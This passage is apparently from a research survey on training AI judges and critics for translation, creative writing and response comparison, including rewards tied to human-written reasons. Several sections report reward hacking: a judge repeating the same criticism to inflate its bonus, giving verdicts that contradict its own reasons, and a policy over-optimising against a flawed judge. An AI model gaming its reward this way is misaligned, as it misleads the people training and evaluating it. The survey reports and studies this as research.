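A direct test would train one model twice on the same annotations, once with the errors and once with only the scores. MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval come close, since both start from Gemma 3 and learn from public WMT data. But Juraska and colleagues entered them in different parts of the 2025 contest, MetricX-25 for predicting scores and GemSpanEval for locating errors.

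MetricX-25 performed poorly in Lavie and colleagues' tests, which measured how well each evaluator ranked different translations of the same segment and how well it ranked whole translation systems. A perfect score on either measure is 1. Over the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations, MetricX-25 scored 0.530 on segments and 0.711 on systems. chrF, a much simpler method that counts the short strings of characters a translation shares with the reference, scored 0.554 and 0.789. GPT-4.1, which was prompted for a score without special training, scored lower than both on segments (0.489) but highest of all on systems (0.849).

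Lavie and colleagues were surprised that the simple methods did so well and could not fully explain it. chrF had the advantage of using a professional translation for comparison. The texts were also longer and harder than in earlier years, and trained evaluators tend to do worse on unfamiliar subject matter. Another possible reason is that most of the human scores came from a newer procedure, in which annotators mark errors without categorising them and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100.

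Evaluators did much worse at locating errors. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best systems in the 2025 contest had F1 scores of 9–13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. F1 falls when a system misses errors or raises false alarms. *In the Blind* (2026) tested xCOMET on documents from the same contest that contained at least one error. xCOMET found 46% of the errors that people had marked, but only 20% of the errors it reported matched one of theirs. In all seven language pairs, it tended to report fewer minor errors where people had marked more errors.

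Some of these failures may be due to incomplete reference annotations. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), three professional linguists independently annotated 600 English–Russian translations from recent contests. The contest annotators had found only 12% of the errors these linguists marked. An evaluator that notices real errors would look oversensitive when scored against the contest annotations.

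Popov and colleagues used two of the linguists as the reference and the third as a human benchmark. They gave general-purpose models a short description of the task and two examples that several linguists had annotated together until they agreed on the errors. The table shows how well each judge found errors, and how often it gave the better of two translations the better MQM score.

| Judge | Finding errors (F1) | Choosing the better translation |
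|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 45.5 | 75.3% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 24.3 | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1 with two examples | 48.5 | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with two examples | 48.7 | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with two examples | 43.4 | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with two examples | 47.9 | 74.7% |

Three of the prompted models matched the reference linguists' error annotations slightly better than the third linguist did. These models are far larger than xCOMET and mostly newer, so the result doesn't show that prompting is better than training. It does suggest that a few expert critiques can help a lot if they are good. With no examples, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 39.3. Examples from the contest annotations lowered it to 37.0, while two of the linguists' examples, chosen to cover many kinds of error, raised it to 44.8.

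But finding more of the right errors didn't reliably lead to better choices between translations. GPT-4.1 found errors better than Gemini 3 Flash but was 7 points worse at choosing. The contest examples that made GPT-5.2 worse at finding errors generally improved its choices. To rank two translations, a judge must also decide how much each error matters, and Popov and colleagues found that both models and experts often underrated serious errors.

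Other recent results are also ambiguous. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, in *CompactQE*, had small open models list MQM errors, suggest corrections and give a score in one response. These models agreed with human rankings of translation systems better than fine-tuned evaluators did, but it is unclear how much listing the errors helped. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, entered the 2026 contest with a prompt that asks for a score but no errors or reasons. Several prompts had performed about equally well on earlier data, and they chose this one partly because it was cheap. The contest's published findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

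For someone fixing a translation, a list of errors is clearly more useful than a score, but there is much less evidence that producing the list makes an evaluator agree more closely with experts about which translation is best.

### Writers' edits as training data

Creative writing is a harder test of taste, because a cliché isn't wrong in the way that translating "italiano" as "Spanish" is. In 2024, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu released LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), a dataset whose annotations resemble MQM's but include corrections. Professionally trained writers marked weak passages in AI-written paragraphs, labelled the faults, such as clichés or unnecessary exposition, and rewrote the passages. They made about eight edits per paragraph and scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. LAMP has 1,282 pairs of fiction and non-fiction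 paragraphs.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,000 of these pairs to train reward models for writing. The best one started from ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. It was trained on four examples from each pair. In two it had to pick the better paragraph, once in each order, and in the other two it had to score a single paragraph. The training data left out the writers' labels for the faults, so the model, like Apple's reward models for web pages, learned only from the results of the critiques.

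The researchers tested the effect of explanations on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The writers hadn't explained their edits, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote explanations based on a few examples by two professional writers. Llama was right on 57.6% of new comparisons when it was trained only to choose the better paragraph. Accuracy rose to 67.3% when it also learned to write the explanation, and to 70.2% when the explanation was part of the input during training. The models saw no explanations during the test.

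This is better evidence that reasons help a judge than anything in the translation results, because the model and the pairs stay the same. Claude wrote most of the reasons, though, and ModernBERT did better without any. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain this, since they updated all of ModernBERT's parameters but trained Llama with a method that needs fewer computing resources.

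The test combined 4,729 judgments from five collections. The table compares the best reward model with o3, which had no training on the writers' edits, and with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Always preferring the text that looks less like AI was enough to do well on some collections.

| Collection | What it compares | Reward model | o3 | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI writing | 99.8% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
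| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Art or Artifice | Longer pieces by people and AI | 80.6% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Two human writers | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Two AI answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| **Average** | | **74.3%** | **64.3%** | **65.0%** |

The reward model's 10-point lead over o3 comes entirely from the first two rows. The detector's perfect score shows that Synthetic Mirror requires only recognising AI text, and the reward model was trained on pairs of the same kind as those in LAMP. On the other three collections, o3 averages 70.8% and the reward model 66.3%. Training on the edits evidently taught the model to recognise faults typical of AI writing. These results don't show that it has better taste in general than a model not trained on them, and o3 is no longer a recent model.

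Recognising those faults is useful for improving AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Llama to edit their own drafts as the writers had, by finding weak passages and rewriting them. For each of 100 drafts, the editing model produced 20 revisions, and the researchers discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, the top-scoring revision and a randomly chosen one, with three writers ranking each set. The average ranks, with 1 the best, were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random revision and 1.58 for the top-scoring one. Learning to copy the edits helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from using the reward model to choose among the revisions.

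The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point of each other and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart, so the size of the difference is informative as well as its direction.

Training on edits alone did not teach the model to recognise excellent writing, since every example was an AI draft or a repaired AI draft. To compare AI models with accomplished authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 good paragraphs to the training data. Of these, 100 were by five award-winning authors and were each scored 10, while 80 were published paragraphs by Master of Fine Arts (MFA) students in creative writing and were each scored 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. AI models writing from brief instructions got between 4.8 and 6.6.

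This supports the worry that critiques teach a model what is bad but not what is great, and that the model also needs demonstrations. But the added scores reflect the writers' status, not anyone's judgment of the paragraphs. MFA students also got a median of 8.6 on the test, almost as high as the famous authors, even though their training examples had scored 2.5 points lower. The retrained model may mostly have learned to give human writing high scores.

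### Fine-tuning on authors' complete works

The strongest evidence for learning from demonstrations comes from another study led by Chakrabarty, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). It tested whether AI could imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, as well as trained writers could. Twenty-eight writers from leading American MFA programmes wrote three imitations of each author, each up to 450 words long. Every writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain.

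GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, first worked from the same instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. Each copy learned to reproduce its author's passages from these descriptions. The training data excluded the original passages that the human writers had imitated, and it included no comments on the strengths of the author's writing or the flaws in the model's.

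Readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. Together they made 10,920 choices, half about which passage was closer to the author's style and half about which was better written. The study reports the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, this ratio is

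$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

Squaring exaggerates the preferences, so the table also gives approximate probabilities. The probabilities for the fine-tuned models come from the study, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

| AI model and readers | Closer to the author's style: odds ratio | AI chosen | Better written: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, MFA readers | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
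| Prompted, general readers | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, MFA readers | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned, general readers | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

Fine-tuning the AI on good work reversed the experts' preference. They thought the AI passage was better written about a quarter of the time before, and more than half the time after. General readers had already preferred the AI passages for quality, and their preference grew stronger. But they hardly agreed with one another about quality (0.08 before and 0.12 after, where 0 is chance), while the experts, who were MFA readers, agreed much more (0.41 and 0.67). This gives anyone training a judge of prose good reason to pay for expert readers.

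Fine-tuning also removed some of the faults that the LAMP writers had marked by hand. Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a passage looking AI-written and MFA readers preferring the other passage. Afterwards they accounted for about 1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each model apparently learned to avoid clichés as its author does from the books alone, without any critiques.

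The comparison was somewhat unequal, since the fine-tuned models had trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers received 20 excerpts. That may explain why the models' advantage with MFA readers was so much larger for style than for quality. The passages were also short, and the instructions largely specified what should happen in them, so the results are little evidence of how well the models can invent or sustain a story. More importantly, no model in the study learned from critiques, so the study shows that demonstrations can work very well, but not that they work better than the same amount of expert criticism.

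The study also tests only writing, and GPT-4o shows how far writing and judging can diverge. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, the ordinary GPT-4o preferred the human passage in only 7.5% of the Synthetic Mirror pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. Fine-tuned copies of the same model, by contrast, wrote passages that experts preferred to those of trained writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't ask these copies to judge anything, so their judgment may or may not have improved along with their prose. The study's 1,440 expert verdicts could help test this, because readers had to explain each choice in two or three sentences.

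## Rewarding a judge for the reasons experts gave

In the LAMP experiment, Llama judged prose better after learning to write explanations, but Claude had written most of the explanations it learned from. In 2026, several teams used reasons written by people, and used them to set a reward instead of as text to copy. The judge writes its own reasons and receives a higher reward when they match the ones human annotators gave.

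### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Most generative reward models learn from an outcome reward, which doesn't depend on the reasons they write. This works fairly well in mathematics, because faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number. But a judge choosing between two options will be right half the time by guessing, and each time the reward reinforces the reasoning that came before the guess.

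*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who froze while giving a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and gentle advice. The other explains that such anxiety involves the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge rightly prefers the first, but only because its advice is in a bulleted list. A model trained against this judge may learn to write lists rather than to respond with tact.

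Some simple arithmetic suggests how common this could be. Suppose a judge understands some pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. It will have about as many lucky guesses as unlucky ones, so if its accuracy is $a$, the share of its correct verdicts that are luck is

$$\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

A judge that is right 75% of the time would owe a third of its correct verdicts to luck.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judge models give bad reasons for correct verdicts, by comparing their reasons with those of human annotators on pairs of responses from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The reasons were flawed in 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.24% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with outcome rewards. Gemini was right about 82% of the time on HelpSteer3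 and RM-R1 about 65%. If each judge tossed a coin whenever it couldn't tell which response was better, lucky guesses would make up about 22% of Gemini's correct verdicts and 54% of RM-R1's, not far from the measured rates of flawed reasons. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

"Flawed" here means that the reasons didn't match the annotators' closely enough, so some may have been good reasons that the annotators hadn't mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Pro also compared the two sets of reasons, even for its own verdicts.

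### The human comments in HelpSteer3

In *HelpSteer3*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected human feedback to train one model to comment on answers and another to edit them. The data covers general conversation, programming, science and several languages, and its licence lets anyone reuse it. For each pair of answers, up to three annotators said which was better, explained why and commented on each answer.

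In one example, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have said he was "mesmerized" by her, and explains the difference between a metaphor and a literal claim. The second disclaims any knowledge of a Geoffrey Hurd, summarises Howe's career and states that no sources support the story. The annotators preferred the second answer, mainly because they could find no evidence that Howe had made the remark. They also thought the discussion of metaphor was irrelevant.

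Human reasons like these are available for tens of thousands of pairs. But many of them also concern facts and relevance, which a careful person can check, so they are less informative about a designer's or novelist's judgment.

### A bonus for making the same core arguments

Wang, Wang and colleagues call their method RM-NLHF, after the paper's title. An inexpensive model, GPT-5-mini, reads the judge's reasons and the human ones and picks out the core arguments in each, meaning those strong enough to decide the comparison on their own. An argument matches only if it makes the same point about the same answer. If the human list has $n_h$ core arguments, the judge's has $n_j$, and $t$ of them match, the F1 score is

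$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{n_h + n_j}.$$

The judge then earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5, \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A response in the wrong format costs a point. The researchers pay no bonus for good reasons with a wrong verdict, because they found that wrong verdicts almost always came with bad reasons.

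The bonus helps most on pairs that the judge already gets right. The training method, GRPO, has the judge assess each pair eight times and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If all eight verdicts are right, an outcome reward scores them equally and the judge learns nothing from that pair. With the bonus, attempts with better reasons still score above average.

Under GPT-5-mini's instructions, if the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, only that error counts. For the two median functions, the scorer might treat the wrong result for even-length lists as fatal. A judge that mentioned only this error would get an F1 of 1. If it also mentioned that the function reorders the caller's list, its F1 would fall to 0.67, which still earns the bonus. A third argument, however good, would lower its F1 to 0.5 and lose the bonus. The subtler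 complaint about reordering, which a test would probably miss, would therefore earn nothing and could contribute to losing the bonus.

The researchers chose this scoring method using a test on only 49 samples, which they had labelled by hand. When models were asked directly whether a judge's critique was correct, without seeing the human one, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73%. Comparing core arguments with the human critique raised these figures to 86% and 92%. The improvement from seeing the human critique is too large to be an accident, but there is much weaker evidence for choosing one way of comparing over another. GPT-5-mini was right on 42 samples with F1 and 42 with recall, the share of human arguments that the judge had mentioned, and the next best score was 40. With so few samples, the true accuracy of the chosen method could be anywhere from about 73% to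 93%.

The judge also learned to exploit the score. When the researchers rewarded recall, it produced far too many criticisms. F1 discourages this because each unmatched argument lowers the score. In longer training runs, though, the judge learned to repeat the same criticism, and the bonus kept rising while the verdicts got worse. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini to give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

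### Predicting the bonus where nobody wrote a critique

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. In a smaller experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues first tried giving the bonus on the pairs with critiques and using the ordinary outcome reward on the rest. This did worse than using the outcome reward on all pairs, and they attribute the result to conflicting signals.

They therefore trained a second model to predict the reward. It starts as a copy of the judge with a new final layer that outputs a number. It learns from the HelpSteer3 pairs which of the judge's critiques earned the bonus, then estimates the bonus for pairs without a human critique. The judge's writing changes as training goes on, so a fixed predictor becomes less accurate. The researchers prevented this by updating the predictor at every step, before using its estimates.

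To measure the effect of the bonus, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with and without it and tested both versions on seven collections of human preferences and other comparisons. The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without. But the seven scores it lists for the judge with the bonus average 63.4%, so the improvement is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The judge with the bonus did better on all seven, with gains of 0.4, 1.0 and 2.0 points on the three collections of writing. On two of those three, it was still right only 54% and 55% of the time.

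The corrected average also affects a claim about how far the HelpSteer3 critiques generalise. The researchers also trained the predictor with the pairs that had no critiques, using rough guesses as labels, and concluded that training on HelpSteer3 alone was better. After the correction, the two versions scored almost the same, at 63.4% and 63.3%.

The bonus did change the judge's reasons. Without it, the critiques used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs and relied on praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". With it, they used 4,436, and words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common. The bonus also made the judge more useful for training another model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests where AI models judge the answers, a model trained against the judge with the bonus beat one trained against the judge without it in 52% of comparisons and lost in 39%. Its answers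 were also shorter, so the AI judges weren't simply rewarding length.

### Matching reasons one at a time

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also used HelpSteer3 but compared reasons in more detail. Before training, GPT-5 rewrites the annotators' comments on each pair as a list of separate, specific criticisms. For the Thatcher question, the three criticisms are the unsupported claim about Howe, the failure to refute the user's premise directly, and the irrelevant discussion of metaphor.

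In this step, GPT-5 is instructed to keep only problems that it can tie to evidence in the answers, and to discard praise, vague impressions and statements that conflict with each other. It would drop a remark that a piece "flows naturally", for example. This makes the list easier to match, but it would also exclude an editor's reliable feeling that a paragraph is lifeless, unless the editor could say where the problem was.

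The judge also lists its reasons, starting with the most important. A second model matches them one-to-one with the human reasons, so one sweeping remark can't count as several matches. Partial matches earn partial credit. The researchers call the average share of human reasons that a judge recovers its *rationale consistency*.

One example uses a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred the second set of ads and gave four reasons:

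- The first set never names the product.
- It uses hashtags, which the experts thought unsuitable for ads.
- It exceeds 100 characters.
- The second set leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose the second set. o3 found three of the four reasons, missing only the hashtags, while o3-mini found none. It praised the emoji and clear labels, and it credited the set with respecting the limit because of the heading "Under 100 Characters". Across the 1,000 pairs in the main test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. None of the 19 models scored much above 40% on rationale consistency.

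Wang, Liu and colleagues call this problem "deceptive alignment", a term that in AI safety usually means that a model hides its real aims to get through training. o3-mini gave worse reasons, but nothing in these results suggests that it was hiding anything.

To train a judge, the researchers turn the matches into a reward using average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. Let $P_k$ be the fraction of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match a human one. Average precision adds up $P_k$ at each position where there is a match and divides by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match,

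$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{3}{4}\right) \approx 0.69.$$

With the same three matches at positions two, three and four, the average precision would be only 0.48. The final reward is the average precision if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Later work calls this method RC-GRPO.

This is stricter than RM-NLHF, which gives a judge a reward of 1 for a correct verdict even if none of its reasons match. Here such a judge gets no reward, the same as for a wrong verdict. The reward still has to depend on the verdict, because when the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

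The method is more lenient about reasons listed after the last match, which don't reduce the judge's reward. The researchers set no limit on the length of the list during training, so a judge could add weak reasons at the end that might produce another match. The rule for matching prevents one vague reason from counting several times, but it doesn't prevent this padding.

### Better verdicts and better reasons

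Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, once with the outcome reward and once with the combined reward. The table shows their accuracy on two standard tests. RM-Bench includes answers with subtle errors and distracting differences in style, and JudgeBench has hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | Chat part of RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
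|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome | 83.6% | 72.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome × reasons | 86.7% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome | 84.9% | 68.7% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome × reasons | 87.1% | 74.9% | 82.0% |

The larger judge's scores of 87.1% and 82.0% were the best in the paper's comparison. Both models improved on both tests, so luck is an unlikely explanation. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the larger judge's 6.3-point lead there amounts to 22 pairs. Most of the answers on both tests are verifiably right or wrong. The chat questions come closer to testing taste, and the gains on them were 3.4 and 6.2 points.

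The training also changed the judge's reasons. The next table shows rationale consistency on new HelpSteer3 pairs and on a separate set of 207 writing comparisons that different annotators judged.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Outcome reward | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Outcome × reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Outcome reward made the judge's reasons worse on both sets. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward this share fell to 0.05%, but the judge would have learned to stop praising whether or not it had become more perceptive, because the human lists contain only criticisms and praise could never earn a match.

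The creative-writing column matters most for taste. Rewarding human reasons prevented the decline that outcome training caused, but the judge finished only 1.4 points above where it started. Although it got much better at giving the reasons HelpSteer3 annotators give, it barely improved at giving those of people judging essays, reviews and fiction. The writing set may also understate the difficulty, because the researchers removed the 143 of its original 350 comparisons on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the remaining comparisons aren't about style. In one, the annotators' main complaint about a popular-science article was that the writer had mistaken a device called Oz for a professor.

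A model trained against the new judge improved at creative writing. It scored 69.1% on the creative part of Arena Hard, compared with 62.0% for a model trained against the outcome-only judge and 41.1% before either kind of training. On the other difficult requests, the gain over the outcome-only judge was about 2 points, and the margins of error overlapped. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain small requirements, such as a word limit or a required story element, and that the new judge checks them more carefully. If that is right, the model learned to follow instructions better, which is valuable but different from writing better sentences.

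### Reasons written by Gemini

Lai and colleagues asked whether a judge's reasons affect a model trained only on its verdicts. They compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%). RRM-32B gave misaligned reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40%. The model trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving. The model trained against RRM-32B over-optimised, earning steadily higher rewards while its actual performance collapsed. The two judges differ in other ways too, so bad reasons may not have been the cause.

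The paper's training method gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the reasons cover the decisive points in a reference explanation. For a 14-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3, 29.2% of correct verdicts had misaligned reasons under this method, compared with 46.9% under outcome reward. A model trained against that judge averaged 61.7% on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and general ability, compared with 59.4% for the outcome-only judge and 59.1% for the same judge without any training. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the corresponding figures were 59.7%, 57.6% and 58.1%. Outcome training therefore had little or no value here, while rewarding reasons added about two points.

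The share of pairs for which a judge gave both the right verdict and matching reasons predicted these averages far better than accuracy did. Its correlation with them was above 0.92 on all three test sets, while accuracy's was at most 0.38. But there were only a handful of judges, and one that failed as badly as RRM-32B can have a large effect on a correlation.

However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' comments into one explanation. The other datasets only recorded which answer people preferred, so Gemini had to infer why. Much of this training therefore rewards a judge for matching a stronger model's guess at human reasons. Gemini may have given a good reason for a preference when the annotator simply liked the longer answer.

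### Good reasons that the annotators left out

All three methods assume the reference reasons are the right ones. But people rarely write down everything they notice, and two experts can prefer the same answer for different reasons. A judge might lose reward for a sound criticism because the annotators hadn't mentioned it.

The Thatcher example shows how. GPT-5 matched all three human reasons, with its first, third and fourth. Its second was that the first answer had wrongly turned to Geoffrey Howe when the user may have meant Douglas Hurd, a real member of Thatcher's cabinet. This is a good catch. One of the annotators had made it too, but the step that turned comments into a list discarded it as extraneous. GPT-5 wasn't in training, but under the training formula its average precision would have been

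$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{4}\right) \approx 0.81,$$

whereas leaving out the remark about Hurd would have earned it a perfect 1. In fairness, the other answer made the same mistake, so the remark is a weak reason for preferring either.

The advertisements raise a related problem because the experts' reason is itself debatable. The request sets a "count limit" of 100 without a unit, and the experts took it to mean characters. If the user meant words, all four ads in the first set combined would be under the limit. A judge that interpreted the request this way could reason well and still miss a quarter of the available matches.

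Lai and colleagues reply that the problem is mostly theoretical. Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely gave misaligned reasons in their tests, and they infer that good judges converge on the same logic. That argument would be stronger if people had written the reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons failed to match in 12.4% of its correct verdicts when another Gemini model wrote the reference and did the matching. The figure was 26.1% when Wang, Wang and colleagues compared its reasons directly with the human comments. The two studies also had different rules for what counts as a match, so the gap doesn't prove that the Gemini models share a way of thinking. But strong models agreeing with Gemini is poor evidence that experts would agree with one another.

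Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that models can't yet replace human annotators, because even the best models recover only about 40% of the human reasons. But they don't report a second expert's score, so a judge that scores 40% on HelpSteer3 could be close to human level or well below it. Suppose a pair of responses has eight valid criticisms and each expert mentions four at random. Two equally good experts would then recover only half of each other's reasons on average. In Popov and colleagues' translation study, the third linguist's F1 against the other two was only 45.5.

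Training can still work when the annotators' lists of reasons are incomplete. GRPO compares attempts at the same pair, so an omission does no harm if it affects all the attempts equally. Over thousands of pairs, a judge will still do best by giving the reasons that annotators often give. But a criticism that only one expert in ten would think of lowers the expected reward whenever it displaces a more common one, so the judge learns to favor common criticisms. This is a small loss for checking facts, but in design or fiction the unusual criticism may be the reason for consulting an expert.

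Having three annotators per pair helps if the merged list keeps what only one of them noticed. Researchers could also show the judge's unmatched reasons to an expert and give credit for the valid ones, much as Saunders and colleagues had people check the critiques their model wrote. That would be expensive during training, but a few hundred pairs would be enough to estimate how often these rewards penalize good criticism. RM-NLHF's smaller bonus reduces the penalty, because a correct verdict with unlisted reasons still earns most of the reward, but it also gives more reward to lucky guesses.

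Wang, Wang and colleagues also mention that people in different regions or cultures may have different preferences, so the HelpSteer3 critiques may not suit them. Adding more annotators from the same group wouldn't fix this.

In *DUAL RM*, Liang, Wang and colleagues object to checking a judge's reasons because each checker needs another to check it, and the process keeps coming back to costly human annotation. They reward the judge's reasoning for its effect on the quality of the responses rather than for its correctness.

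## Rewarding a critic when its advice improves the work

A reward for matching experts' reasons requires experts who have written down everything that mattered. Researchers can avoid this requirement by revising the work according to a critique and checking whether the work improves. Some have fine-tuned the model that did the work on the improved version. Others have kept that model fixed and rewarded the critic whose advice led to the improvement, so no human has to write a critique.

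### Turning critiques into demonstrations

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, called their method Imitation learning from Language Feedback, or ILF. It grew out of work on summaries that some of them had published in 2022. For code, it has five steps:

1. A model attempts some programming tasks, and the researchers keep the programs that fail their tests.
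2. A person explains in a few sentences what is wrong with a program and how to fix it, without writing the code.
3. A second model rewrites the program using the explanation.
4. The researchers discard rewrites that still fail the tests.
5. They fine-tune the first model to produce the surviving rewrites from the task descriptions alone.

In one example, a function should add up every other number in a list but adds up all of them. The critique points this out and suggests taking every second element first, and the rewrite changes `sum(lst)` to `sum(lst[::2])`. The first model then trains on the request and the correct function but not the critique, so the feedback reaches it only as a demonstration. Apple's researchers similarly had a model carry out designers' comments, but they made preference pairs instead of demonstrations and had no tests to catch bad revisions.

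The experiment used CodeGen-Mono, a now very old 6-billion-parameter model, and basic Python problems. Paid annotators wrote a critique and a repair for each faulty program. The second model learned from 44 of these repairs how to rewrite code, and 78 of its successful rewrites became the training data for the first model. The table shows how often the first model's programs passed the tests on 100 other tasks.

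| Training data | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The collection's own reference programs | 22% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| Rewrites based on human critiques | 36% |
| InstructGPT's rewrites based on its own critiques | 19–25% |

ILF worked much better than training on the reference programs, but so did training on the human repairs, which are also demonstrations. With only 100 tasks, the 3-point gap between ILF and the repairs is weak evidence of a real difference. Chen and colleagues found that the reference programs contained more code to which the model assigned low probability, and they suggest that repaired versions of the model's own attempts were easier to learn from. If so, the advantage came mostly from starting with the model's own work, and a correction would work as well as a critique. Critiques may still be quicker to write than corrections, but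 the annotators' average of 27 minutes covers both, so the study doesn't show how much quicker.

The source of the critiques seemed to matter. In a sample of 50, InstructGPT found nothing wrong with the faulty program 14% of the time, and it addressed 1.1 bugs per critique, compared with 1.8 for people. When GPT-3.5 rewrote programs using the human critiques, the trained model scored 34%, so the advantage of human critiques doesn't depend on the specially trained rewriter. That advantage is still a little puzzling, because every program used for training had passed its tests, whoever wrote the critique. The researchers expected the gap between human and model critiques to narrow as models improved.

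Annotators described the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. A model then wrote five revisions of each summary and, since summaries have no tests to pass, picked the one that seemed to follow the feedback best. After training on the chosen revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries that beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. Training it on 5,000 human-written summaries instead gave 28.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The selection step was weak. The model's picks beat random ones 56% of the time, while the longest revision beat them 65% of the time.

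Critiques turned into demonstrations worked at least as well as ordinary demonstrations, and for code they required very little data. But the study measured only what the trained models produced, not whether they could tell good work from bad.

### Paying for successful revisions

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the critic instead. Their method, CTRL, first fine-tunes a critic on synthetic critiques of code, produced with the help of results from running the code, and then trains it with reinforcement learning. The critic comments on a program, a second model revises the program using the comments, and the critic's reward depends on whether the revision is correct. The second model never changes, so the critic can earn more reward only by writing more useful comments.

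Xie and colleagues report that the critic also helped solvers stronger than the one it trained with. On the most favourable test, repeated rounds of critique and revision slightly more than doubled the pass rate, a relative increase of 106.1%.

### Useful advice and unreliable verdicts

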